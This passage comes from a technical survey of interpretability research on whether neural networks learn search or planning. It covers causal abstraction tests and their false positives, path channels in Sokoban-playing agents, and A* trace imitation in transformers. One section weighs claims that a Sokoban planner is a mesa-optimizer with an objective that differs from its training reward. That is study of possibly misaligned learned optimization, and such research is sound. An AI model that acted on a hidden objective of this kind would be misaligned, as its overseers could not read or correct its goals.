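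Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a network that can do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely.

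### Replies to the theorem

The most important reply is that a map that exists in theory may not generalize. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. When they fitted the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained model. For the trained model, the flexible map still gave perfect accuracy and the linear map fairly high accuracy. Testing on different names therefore removed the false positive while still supporting the claim about the trained network.

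The flexible maps also failed on one vector-task algorithm that copies the first vector and then computes the answer in one step, with accuracy staying near 50%. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training examples from 1,280,000 to 1,000, the map reached over 99% accuracy on those examples. This suggests that the map exists, in line with the theorem, but is too complicated for their method to learn from the full data.

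Requiring a map to generalize helps, but does not completely solve the problem. In the main experiments, the maps for random networks did generalize to new sentences, as long as the names were familiar. A researcher therefore has to choose test data that differ from the training data in a way that makes a false map fail. Geiger and colleagues also think that questions about admissible maps are best studied together with generalization and prediction.

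*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves that $\phi$ can create false variables even when it is linear. This requires only one direction in the activations that separates the inputs and another that changes the output, and the network does not have to connect the two.

Imagine a language model in which a number $u$ is −1 for sentences about a man and +1 for sentences about a woman, and no later layer uses $u$. Another number, $w$, controls the verb, which is singular when $w$ is negative and plural when it is positive. Both sentences below have singular subjects, so $w = -1$ for each. Consider the linear map

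$$\phi(u, w) = (u,\ w - 2u).$$

The map sends the man's sentence from $(-1, -1)$ to $(-1, 1)$. Replacing the first coordinate with the woman's value gives $(1, 1)$, and mapping back gives $u = 1$ and $w = 1 + 2 = 3$, which makes the verb plural. The test suggests that the subject's gender controls the verb's number, but the model has no such rule, and the map created the connection.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a false variable of this type in Pythia-1B, a real language model. They also found one in Llama 3.1 8B that researchers might easily have believed in. Llama answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly, and a published benchmark proposes that such models use a "carry the one" variable. If Llama does, copying "no carry" from $18 + 11$ into $27 + 64$ should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this change reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear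 map on just two dimensions could.

To check whether the model uses these two dimensions, Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed them. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions gave an average of 99.12%. They also moved the activations to points all over the two-dimensional space and recorded the model's answers. For a real variable, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, activations from ordinary inputs lie in the region that produces those inputs' own output. For the false carry variable, activations from ordinary inputs all lay in a region where the answer stayed the same, and the answer changed only along a direction perpendicular to the one that separated the inputs.

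These checks provide strong but not conclusive evidence. Networks can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop does not prove that the dimensions are unused. Directions that look unrelated may also be part of a real mechanism. Wu and colleagues made the related point in 2024, in reply to an earlier criticism by Makelov and colleagues, that an intervention is not automatically misleading just because it passes through directions that later layers ignore. Even if the carry variable is false, Llama could still have a real one in a nonlinear form.

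These researchers needed cases in which the claim had to be false, such as a model with random weights or a grammatical rule that English does not have, but they did not need a network trained to follow a known algorithm. An investigator studying an agent can create similar cases by running the same search on an untrained copy of the agent and with an absurd algorithm that has as many variables as the proposed one. If the scores in these cases are close to the proposed algorithm's score, that score is weak evidence that the agent implements the algorithm. Algorithm imitators allow a sharper comparison, because researchers can train one network on breadth-first search and another on depth-first search, then test both algorithms on both networks.

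### Several algorithms for one network

Even with a restricted map, more than one algorithm can pass the test. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), where, according to Sutter and colleagues, many algorithms could be aligned with the same network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several maps can also connect the same network to the same high-level model.

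Two algorithms can sometimes describe the same network without causing a problem. Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search can both describe He and colleagues' network, as long as distances stay within its limit, because one is a coarser version of the other. Cases are difficult when the algorithms give conflicting descriptions of what the network does.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example in which four inputs are each 0 or 1, and the task is again to say whether two pairs are alike. One algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and compares the results. Another also checks the left pair but ignores the result and computes the answer directly from all four inputs. Changing the result for the left pair therefore changes the answer in the first algorithm but not in the second.

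Yet each state of one algorithm corresponds to exactly one state of the other. If $d_1$ is the unused check and $d_2$ the final answer, comparing $d_1$ with $d_2$ gives the right pair's result. Changing the left result in the first algorithm corresponds to changing $d_1$ and the rule for $d_2$ together in the second. Both algorithms therefore satisfy the same equation for causal abstraction and differ only in what counts as a single intervention. So whether a network compares two intermediate results depends partly on which sets of neurons a researcher treats as variables. Constructive abstraction narrows the choice by requiring separate groups of neurons, but alignment search relaxes that requirement when it lets $\phi$ mix them.

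Different networks can also learn different methods for the same task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, describes two methods for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Both place numbers on a circle. In the "clock" method, the network adds the two angles. In the "pizza" method, it uses the midpoint between the two points. If the angles are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the midpoint's distance from the centre is

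$$\Big|\cos\frac{\alpha - \beta}{2}\Big|,$$

so the signal is weak when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The clock method has no such weakness. A researcher who had found the circle and stopped there could not have told the two methods apart, but could do so by checking how the strength of the output varies with the difference between the inputs.

The same approach works on the three-node graph. Suppose a rival algorithm always goes through $b$ and never considers the direct edge. A researcher replaces $b$'s distance after the first step with various values:

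| Distance patched in at $b$ | Bellman-Ford's distance for $a$ | Rival's distance for $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |

Both algorithms would score perfectly on a thousand patches with values below 2. Only patches with values above 2 can show whether the network compares the two routes, and that comparison is the part of Bellman-Ford that most resembles search.

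Knowing which algorithm a network was trained to imitate helps here mainly by giving researchers a reason to prefer that algorithm over others that pass the same tests, though the insertion-sort network shows that this preference can be wrong. With enough regularization, training itself may leave few alternatives. He et al. trained their two-task network from four more starting points and found the same shortcut each time, in different neurons.

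An investigator with no reference algorithm has to propose rival algorithms to test. For an agent that seems to plan, these should include at least one method that explains the same behaviour without search. The investigator then finds and runs an intervention that would have different effects under different candidates. If no available intervention distinguishes them, the investigator should report every candidate that passed the tests.

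### Algorithms that fit only some inputs

A high-level model may describe a network correctly on one set of inputs and fail on another. A small network adapted from an example by Geiger and colleagues makes this easy to see. It takes four numbers and has to say whether two pairs are alike. Let $p = |x_1 - x_2|$ and $q = |x_3 - x_4|$. The network computes

$$y = \max\big(0,\ |p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)\big)$$

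and answers "alike" when $y = 0$. If every input is 0 or 1, then $p$ and $q$ are also 0 or 1, and the network is always right. Exchanging the neurons for $p$ or $q$ between runs always has the predicted effect as well. On these inputs, the algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results is a perfect abstraction.

The network gives wrong answers for some other numbers. Suppose neither pair matches, so the right answer is "alike", and let $p$ be the larger difference and $q$ the smaller. The network answers correctly only if $p - q \le 0.99\,(p + q)$, which simplifies to $p \le 199\,q$. With differences of 1 and 0.002, it answers "not alike". If a researcher draws the four inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, the network makes this error in only about 0.7% of cases. Its 99.3% accuracy would look like a nearly perfect algorithm with a little noise, but the errors follow an exact rule.

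The formal definitions allow for such cases, because in Geiger and colleagues' account $\tau$ and $\omega$ may be partial, applying only to some states and interventions. A researcher can therefore claim that the network implements the algorithm on inputs of 0 and 1 and make no claim about other numbers. The researcher has to state this restriction in the claim and test its boundary on new inputs. If researchers only remove the inputs on which the algorithm failed, the score on the remaining inputs will be high for almost any algorithm.

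Another response is to combine algorithms. An agent in a maze might use stored routes in familiar layouts and compare routes in unfamiliar ones. A combined model would select the method using a variable for whether the layout is familiar. If the model is right, patching "unfamiliar" into a run on a familiar maze should make the agent start comparing routes. If nothing in the network corresponds to this variable, the combined model may only be a convenient way of sorting the results. The number of parts also has to stay small, since a model with a separate rule for every input is a lookup table and can describe any behaviour.

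Average accuracy over all interventions can hide whether the agent computes its answer or recalls a stored one. Suppose the agent outputs its first move on the three-node graph and has stored the response "go to $b$". Patches that set $b$'s distance below 2 should not change the best move, so the stored response passes all of them. If nine in ten patches are like this, the agent scores 90% on a test for Bellman-Ford without comparing any routes. Researchers should report accuracy separately for the interventions that ought to change the output.

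Knowing the algorithm makes it much easier to find where an abstraction stops working. Researchers can generate any number of new graphs, compute the correct intermediate values, and plot the errors against size or distance. Mirjanić and colleagues used this approach to discover that their Bellman-Ford network failed whenever it predicted a distance above 1.5. Without a reference algorithm, an investigator can still measure interchange-intervention accuracy separately for different types of input, such as short and long routes or familiar and new layouts. A sharp fall in accuracy on one type would show where the proposed algorithm needs a restriction or a second method, but it would not show what the network does there instead.

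## Search and planning found in agents trained by reward

Some of the best evidence about planning inside outcome-trained agents comes from networks that play Sokoban. Researchers have read plans from these networks' activations, shown that changing the plans changes the behaviour, and traced part of the planning procedure to particular weights. They did this without a reference algorithm. One group also claims to have found a mesa-optimizer, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for planning.

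### The puzzle, the network and the reward

In Sokoban, the agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid and has to push every box onto a target. It can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The studies use levels from Boxoban, a public collection. Each level has four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network in 2019 as the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. To update a square, the network combines numbers from the 3 × 3 patch around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The DRC(3,3) version has three layers and runs them three times before every move, and each repetition is called a "tick". A small network at the end turns the memory into probabilities for the four moves and an estimate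 of the return. The agent is "model-free", which means nobody gave it a model of the game's rules or a search procedure.

Three studies of this network matter most here. They are Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Their rewards differ only in the cost of a step:

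| Event | Reward in Bush et al. | Reward in both Taufeeque et al. studies |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| Pushing a box onto a target | +1 | +1 |
| Pushing a box off a target | −1 | −1 |
| Solving the level | +10 | +10 |

An agent that solves a level in $n$ steps without ever pushing a box off a target therefore gets a return of $14 - 0.1n$ under the second scheme, or 11 for a 30-step solution.

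The reward therefore depends on each box and on speed as well as on final success, but it never gives the network a plan. Training also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, which favours speed even more. A ten-step delay reduces the present value of the final bonus from 10 to about 7.4, while the step penalties for those ten steps add up to at most 1.

### Reading plans with probes

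Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They guessed that a Sokoban agent would store its plan square by square. For each square, they trained one linear probe to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, and another to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both probes also had a "never" class.

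The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers at the square itself and had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 on the four box directions in the second layer. (F1 combines the share of predicted pushes that are correct with the share of actual pushes that the probe finds.) Probes that used the surrounding 3 × 3 patch scored only slightly higher, between 0.93 and 0.94. Probes that used the same patch of the raw board scored about 0.4. The network therefore adds a lot of information about the future and stores it at the square concerned.

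Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list, with separate variables for its next action, the action after that, and so on up to ten steps ahead. It turned out not to. Probes for these variables beat the baseline only slightly, even though they took a whole layer of memory as input and had 64 times as many parameters.

The plans also improve while the agent waits. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those ticks. A set of heuristics that takes time to settle could show the same improvement, so they designed levels in which the waiting needed should depend on distance. Each level has a corridor with one box and target at the far end and another pair at the entrance. The obvious first push puts the nearer box on the nearer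 target, but this blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but it needed two waiting steps to solve that many when the corridor was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14. In the illustrated examples, the decoded route grew backwards from the end of the corridor, and the agent dropped the bad push once the route reached the entrance.

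### Changing the plans

The linear probe for a class, such as "right", has a vector of weights. Bush and colleagues added this vector to the network's memory at a chosen square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ is the memory at square $(x,y)$ and $w_k$ is the vector for class $k$. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. On every step, they added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and they added the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route until the agent set off along it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

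| Layer | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random vector | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most columns, probably because any disturbance along the short route can keep the agent from taking it. Their results also varied greatly between vectors, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points for the agent's route in the last layer. The comparison is clearest for box routes in that layer, where random vectors hardly ever worked.

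Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used a harder test on a DRC(3,3) network they had trained themselves. They intervened at individual steps of difficult levels not designed for the purpose. Their box probe changed the direction of a push as intended in 49.3% of cases, while their agent probe worked in only 7.1%. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the rates rose to 82.5% and 20.7%. They justify this more generous measure on the grounds that the network often doesn't make a push that would get a box stuck. But the 82.5% figure shows only that researchers can usually change the direction of a push, not that they can choose the new direction freely.

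The 98.8% and 20.7% figures for the agent's own route don't contradict each other, because the two tests measured different things. Bush and colleagues edited a whole route on every step. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square and left the rest of the memory as it was, so the other squares still contained the old plan.

### Pacing before the first push

At the start of some levels, the agent walks in a loop without touching a box. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1, but Taufeeque and colleagues suggested that training favoured the loop because it gives the network more ticks before the agent does something irreversible.

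They found 13,702 such loops on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. On the hard levels, the box probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of a loop and 68% at comparable moments outside loops, so the agent tends to loop when its plan is poor. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early loops disappeared.

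They also retrained the network with a "wait" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more looping steps the new networks replaced with waiting, while the total stayed roughly constant. This is better evidence than the correlations because it shows that changing the reward changes the looping as the hypothesis predicts.

The pacing may not be deliberate. A probe for whether the agent is pacing scored only 31.0%, against 12.8% for a probe that always answers yes, so the network does not seem to have a clear variable for buying time. The policy may simply pace when no plan is strong enough to produce a push. Training would favour this behaviour whether or not it is deliberate.

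### Path channels

The 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues looks inside the same network as their 2024 study and finds that the probes had been unnecessary. Many single channels already represent the plan. A high number in a "box right" channel at some square means that the agent will push a box right from that square. They call these "path channels". The three layers have 96 channels in total:

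| Group | Channels | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will move in this direction from this square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will move in this direction from this square |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's very next move |
| Entities | 8 | Mostly the locations of targets |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

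The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. To test their importance, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what each of these channels had stored from the previous step, which removed long-term information but let the network recompute the channel from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. There are more path channels than other channels, but erasing the stored information in a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

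Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps ten to fifty. The network needs both because two boxes may pass through the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the later push until the agent has made the earlier one, and the later push then moves into a short-term channel.

The researchers also changed the channels directly to make the agent take a different action, and again counted a success if any alternative worked.

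| What they changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe from the 2024 study | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent probe from the 2024 study | 20.7% |

For boxes, the channels are hardly better than the probe, and the margins of error overlap. For the agent's own movements, the channels are much better. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to probes also putting weight on channels that correlate with the plan but have no causal effect. The agent channels still score only 53.2% because they control behaviour only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. The near-perfect score for the next-action channels is the least informative, since those channels feed directly into the choice of move and give no evidence of planning.

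### How the network builds a plan

The network starts with short fragments of paths. Weights that respond to the image of the board activate path channels at squares next to each box, in directions leading away from the box, and at squares next to each target, in directions leading towards the target.

Other weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then extend the fragments. If the plan is to push a box right from one square, the box will end up on the next square to the right, so the network strengthens "right" there too. It also extends paths backward from targets. The kernels for turning a corner are weaker, so a path normally continues straight until something blocks it.

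A simplified formula shows how the parts fit together. Let $r_x$ be the strength of the plan to push right from square $x$ in a row, and let $d_x$ be the strength of the plan to push down from the same square. If we ignore the network's gates, the new input to $r_x$ is roughly

$$u_x = \alpha\, r_{x-1} + \beta\, r_{x+1} - \gamma\, d_x + b_x$$

The $\alpha$ term extends paths forwards, the $\beta$ term extends them backwards, and the $\gamma$ term makes the two directions compete. The input from the board, $b_x$, is positive beside boxes and targets and negative at walls.

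Suppose a box is on square 1 and its target is on square 4, so the agent has to push right from squares 1, 2 and 3. The board sets $r_1 = 1$ next to the box and $r_3 = 1$ next to the target. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and no competing plan, square 2 receives $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, and the two fragments join. If there is a wall on square 3, then $r_3 = -2$ and square 2 receives $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. On the next update, the same weights that extend good paths carry this negative value back to square 1, which weakens the plan there, and another direction can take over.

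Taufeeque and colleagues show this pruning in a level where the network first extends a path from the target into a dead end. Negative values spread back from the wall, the path fades back to an earlier junction, and the network extends the other branch. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept a plan through the wall. In cases from 512 levels, this kind of intervention prevented the pruning 85.1% of the time for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term channels also use negative values for other purposes, which may explain the lower figure.

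Competition between directions determines which path the agent follows. In one level, a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Both plans are active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights that connect the "down" and "right" channels, both plans stayed active. In the intact network, the surviving box path is copied into the agent channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box, and the network extracts the next move.

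This account made a successful prediction about the network's limits. On boards much larger than those in training, plans fade as they get longer. The network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, and waiting did not help. If the extension weights are responsible, strengthening them should allow longer plans. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 × 25. (For boards of this size, the researchers had to replace the final part of the network, which only accepts the training size, with a simple probe for the next action.)

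Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most of them showed the same competition between directions. The evidence for these networks is weaker because the researchers labelled their channels automatically and compared average weights, but did not repeat the interventions. The account of the main network leaves 21 channels unlabelled. It also does not explain how the agent decides to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

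### Is the planner a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work establishes that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They point to the network's planning process and to what they regard as a learned value function in its path channels. High values mark moves that lead towards targets, negative values mark moves that lead into obstacles, and the network picks the path with the higher values. They add that this value function differs from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty of 0.1 per step. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network "a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" in the slides for a conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, but describe what they found as only "sort of a value function".

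Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as a system that searches and scores its options on an objective it represents internally. The network meets the first condition reasonably well. It builds several partial plans at once, drops some because they hit obstacles, and chooses between the rest. The group that found this had concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network did not search, partly because they had seen no sign of several plans being active at once. But in the level with two equally good routes, the network does have more than one plan active at the same time.

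Their other reason still holds. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value and did not find one. The 2025 study does not find a value separate from the plan either. The number that supposedly scores a push to the right from some square is the same number that represents the plan to make that push, so a researcher could not raise the plan's score without strengthening the plan itself.

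The network has an explicit estimate of its return, which training uses to judge how well each action turned out. Probes can recover this estimate almost perfectly from the network's memory averaged over the whole board. Both studies suggest the network gets the estimate by roughly counting the squares in its plan. If so, it computes the estimate from a plan it already has, and nothing suggests that it uses the estimate to choose between plans.

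The target channels are a more promising place to look for a goal, since the network builds its plans backwards from the targets. But they record the targets' locations, which any competent method would need, and do not score anything.

An experiment on path length shows that the network's choices are far from an explicit evaluation of the routes. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and wrote both into its memory, each with two squares missing before the target. The network completed both and took the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it took the shorter one. It seems to pick whichever path connects first and most strongly. In ordinary levels this is usually the shorter path, because all paths grow at about the same speed.

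Breadth-first search finds routes with the fewest steps for the same reason, without comparing the lengths of complete routes. The missing step cost is therefore weak evidence that the network has a different objective from the training reward. Training could have built the preference for short routes into the speed of the planner, so the network would not need to represent the cost. The pacing experiments support this reading, because the networks' behaviour changed when the researchers changed the cost of waiting.

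One of the failures reported in 2024 is also evidence against the agent having an explicit objective. In a small level, the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target. A system that scored complete plans by the number of boxes on targets would reject this plan. The network seems to plan for each box separately, with only a limited check on whether the plans work together.

The claim can be defended under a looser definition, in which the criterion for choosing a plan may be spread through the weights that extend and prune paths. The network requires a path to connect a box to a target without hitting anything, which is a criterion of a sort. But the looser definition blurs the distinction Hubinger and colleagues meant to draw. The evidence shows that the network learned to plan, but not yet that it has an objective researchers could read or change separately from the plans.

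A useful next experiment would be to write a false target into the target channels at an empty square. If the network then planned routes to that square in many different levels, it would have a goal location that guides its planning, which is at least part of an objective. The closest existing result is discouraging, though. The 2024 study used a probe for which target the agent would fill next, and changing the representation it identified affected behaviour in only 13.2% of cases, even on the generous measure.

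### Other agents trained by reward

In a better-known agent, by contrast, researchers can locate a goal but have not demonstrated a planner. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), Mini and colleagues studied a network trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. They found eleven channels that track where the cheese is, and could partly redirect the agent by changing them. Finding these channels doesn't show whether the network searches for a route or follows local rules about which turn to take. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly say that research of this kind finds concepts inside networks without analysing the algorithm that uses them.

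*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports planning-like behaviour in recurrent agents trained in ForageWorld, a partially observable simulated landscape with scattered food and predators. The paper uses methods borrowed from the study of animals, which suit open-ended environments where nobody knows which variables to look for. But patterns in behaviour and neural activity reveal much less about the algorithm than an explanation in terms of weights does, and the bandit agents discussed earlier show how easily sensible behaviour can look like search.

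Results on other networks show which features of DRC(3,3) matter. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in a version with nine layers and one tick, but only in some of its layers. They also report evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan and in a Sokoban-playing ResNet, which has no memory between steps. They say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

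Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet of their own in 2024. A probe on all its layers predicted box movements with an F1 score of 84.5%, about as well as the probe on DRC(3,3), but no probe on a single layer scored above 63.9%. The network computes its plan from scratch at every step, so it can't use extra time or refine its plan from one step to the next. They report prediction results for the ResNet but no figures for interventions. The results are therefore good evidence that a plan can be read from the network, but little evidence about how the network makes or uses it.

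### A network shaped like the puzzle

All these Sokoban networks are unusually easy to interpret because their memory is a grid that matches the board and they apply the same weights at every square. A researcher who wants to know what a network plans for a certain square knows where in its memory to look before doing any experiment.

DRC matches the game in movement as well as location. A push moves a box one square, and a convolution with a 3 × 3 kernel can move information the same distance, so a kernel that copies "right" to the next square on the right is a natural way to represent the effect of a push. Minimum pooling helped the Bellman-Ford imitator in a similar way. Guez and colleagues chose a design that makes it easy to spread activation across a board, though they didn't design it to run bidirectional search.

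Bush and colleagues assumed the agent would store its concepts square by square, and they say this assumption probably fails for agents without a spatial architecture. Taufeeque and colleagues say that other networks, including transformers and ordinary recurrent networks, might learn a different algorithm.

But the architecture doesn't determine what the channels contain. In the 2025 study, a regression that used only features of the current board explained the channels poorly, with correlations below 20%. Adding future movements raised the correlation to 66.4% for the box channels. The competition between directions appeared only after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Many channels are also shifted by a square or two relative to the board, and the researchers had to correct for this before the plans became clear.

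Each direction may have its own channel because the network multiplies numbers within each channel separately, which favors keeping variables in separate channels. Reusing the same weights may also help, since the weights that write a plan on one tick must read it on the next. The ResNet has the grid but does not reuse weights from layer to layer, and its plan was spread over several layers. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two networks differ in other ways.

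A direct test would keep the puzzle and the reward but remove the match between the network's layout and the board's. For example, researchers could train a transformer on a list of the board's squares in an arbitrary fixed order, so that neighbouring squares are no longer next to each other in the input. If probes at each square still found future pushes, and the network still extended its plans from both ends, the puzzle and the reward would explain more of the success in reading DRC's plans. If the agent played equally well but its plans became unreadable, much of that success would be due to DRC's convolutional architecture.

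### Recovery, format and false claims without a reference algorithm

Researchers recovered much of the Sokoban algorithm without labels for intermediate states, a strong penalty to make the weights sparse or a predicted minimal circuit, all of which had helped with imitators. This is encouraging, but the result is less complete than the ten-connection circuit for Bellman-Ford, which solved the task by itself. The evidence for the Sokoban mechanism comes from interventions on parts of a network while the rest of it was still in place. The researchers who traced the weights also knew what to look for, because Bush and colleagues had already seen plans growing from both ends.

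The lesson about format carries over best, since the Sokoban agents store their plans by position, as most of the earlier networks stored their variables. The variables that could be read from the agents were future actions, which they eventually have to output, and an estimate of return, for which they have a jointly trained decoder. Distances from boxes to targets do not appear to be part of the explanation of how the agents plan. Reward training also produced a parallel method, as training without traces did for sorting.

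False claims about learned search are harder to rule out in agents trained by reward than in networks trained to imitate an algorithm. Probes for the agent's movements predicted them well, but intervening with those probes had little effect on its behavior. To guard against this problem, Bush and colleagues used random vectors as controls, and Taufeeque and colleagues used random sets of channels. These are good controls for whether a representation matters, but they don't test whether some other algorithm would pass the same interventions, as several algorithms can for one network. The experiments with the wall and with the two unequal routes come closer to testing this, because rival accounts predict different results. A planner that compared route lengths would have taken the 7-square route, but the network took the 13-square one.

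## Language models trained on the correctness of their answers

Most language models that reason at length first learned to predict the next word of human text, and their developers then rewarded them for correct answers. If such a model searches, it may have learned to do so from worked solutions in the text, from the reward, or from both, whereas the Sokoban agents were trained only on reward.

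A language model can also search in two places. It produces text one token at a time, with one forward pass through its layers per token. It can write candidate steps in its chain of thought, the text before the answer, and use them on later passes, or it can compare options within a single pass without writing them down. Written search seems much easier to study because anyone can read it, but reading it only helps if the answer depends on the written steps.

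### Learning to write out a search

Some language models are algorithm imitators too. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained transformers to write out runs of A\*, a textbook search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of open nodes, which it has found but not yet explored. It always explores the open node with the smallest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of reaching node $n$ and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the cost from there to the goal. On the three-node graph, let the goal be $a$ and let the estimates be 2 at $b$ and 0 at $a$. Exploring $s$ opens $a$ with $f = 4 + 0 = 4$ and $b$ with $f = 1 + 2 = 3$. A\* therefore explores $b$ first, finds the cheaper route to $a$ and returns it. The trace lists each node that A\* opens or closes, with its costs, and the plan follows. Because A\* scores its candidates, it fits the strict definition of search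 better than breadth-first search does.

Networks trained on these traces found optimal plans more often than larger networks trained on ten times as many examples without traces. Lehnert and colleagues then had a trained network write several traces for each training problem. They kept a new trace if it was shorter than the original and ended in an optimal plan, and trained the network further on the resulting traces. They did not check whether the steps were legal, so this second stage was already close to outcome training. The final network, Searchformer, solved 93.7% of unseen Sokoban puzzles optimally and took up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A\* program it learned from.

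In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained language models to play Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. The training texts came from simple solvers and included the solvers' mistakes. The models' accuracy was 25% higher than that of models trained only on optimal solutions. After fine-tuning, they solved 36% of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the solvers could solve.

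### Correct plans after invalid traces

Writing out a search clearly helped these models, but that doesn't show that they computed their answers from what they wrote. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) examined the traces themselves. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on A\* traces and plans for 500,000 mazes of 30 × 30 squares. A program then replayed each trace the networks wrote and rejected it at the first illegal step, such as entering a wall or closing a node that was not open. It also rejected a legal trace if the plan differed from the path the trace had found.

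One network was trained on "Wilson" mazes, which have no loops. It solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same type, and 97.7% of its correct plans came with a valid trace, meaning a search that A\* could have carried out. A second network was trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, like those used for Searchformer. It solved 56.2%, and only 81.1% of its correct plans came with a valid trace.

The link was weaker on problems harder than those in training. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another network on Wilson mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens and tested it on shorter and longer ones:

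| Length of the A\* trace | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 (training range) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

This test is strict, since one malformed line makes a trace of thousands of tokens invalid. A trace could contain such an error and the network could still rely on the rest of it. The clearest failures are legal traces that lead to a different plan from the one the network gives. This happened in 8.2% of the first network's responses across all test mazes, counting both right and wrong plans. In those cases, the network did not simply take its plan from the search it had written.

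Trace length was also an unreliable guide to how much searching a problem needed. For the first network, the rank correlation between trace length and problem difficulty was 0.98 on Wilson mazes but 0.02 on Searchformer-style mazes.

### Training on the wrong traces

Valmeekam and colleagues also shuffled the traces, so that each training maze came with the correct plan but the trace of an unrelated maze. If the networks solved mazes by learning A\*, this should have severely hurt their performance. But the network trained on shuffled Wilson traces solved 83.3% of Wilson mazes, compared with 79.9% for correct traces and 10.0% for plans without traces. On Searchformer-style mazes, training on shuffled traces gave 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for correct traces.

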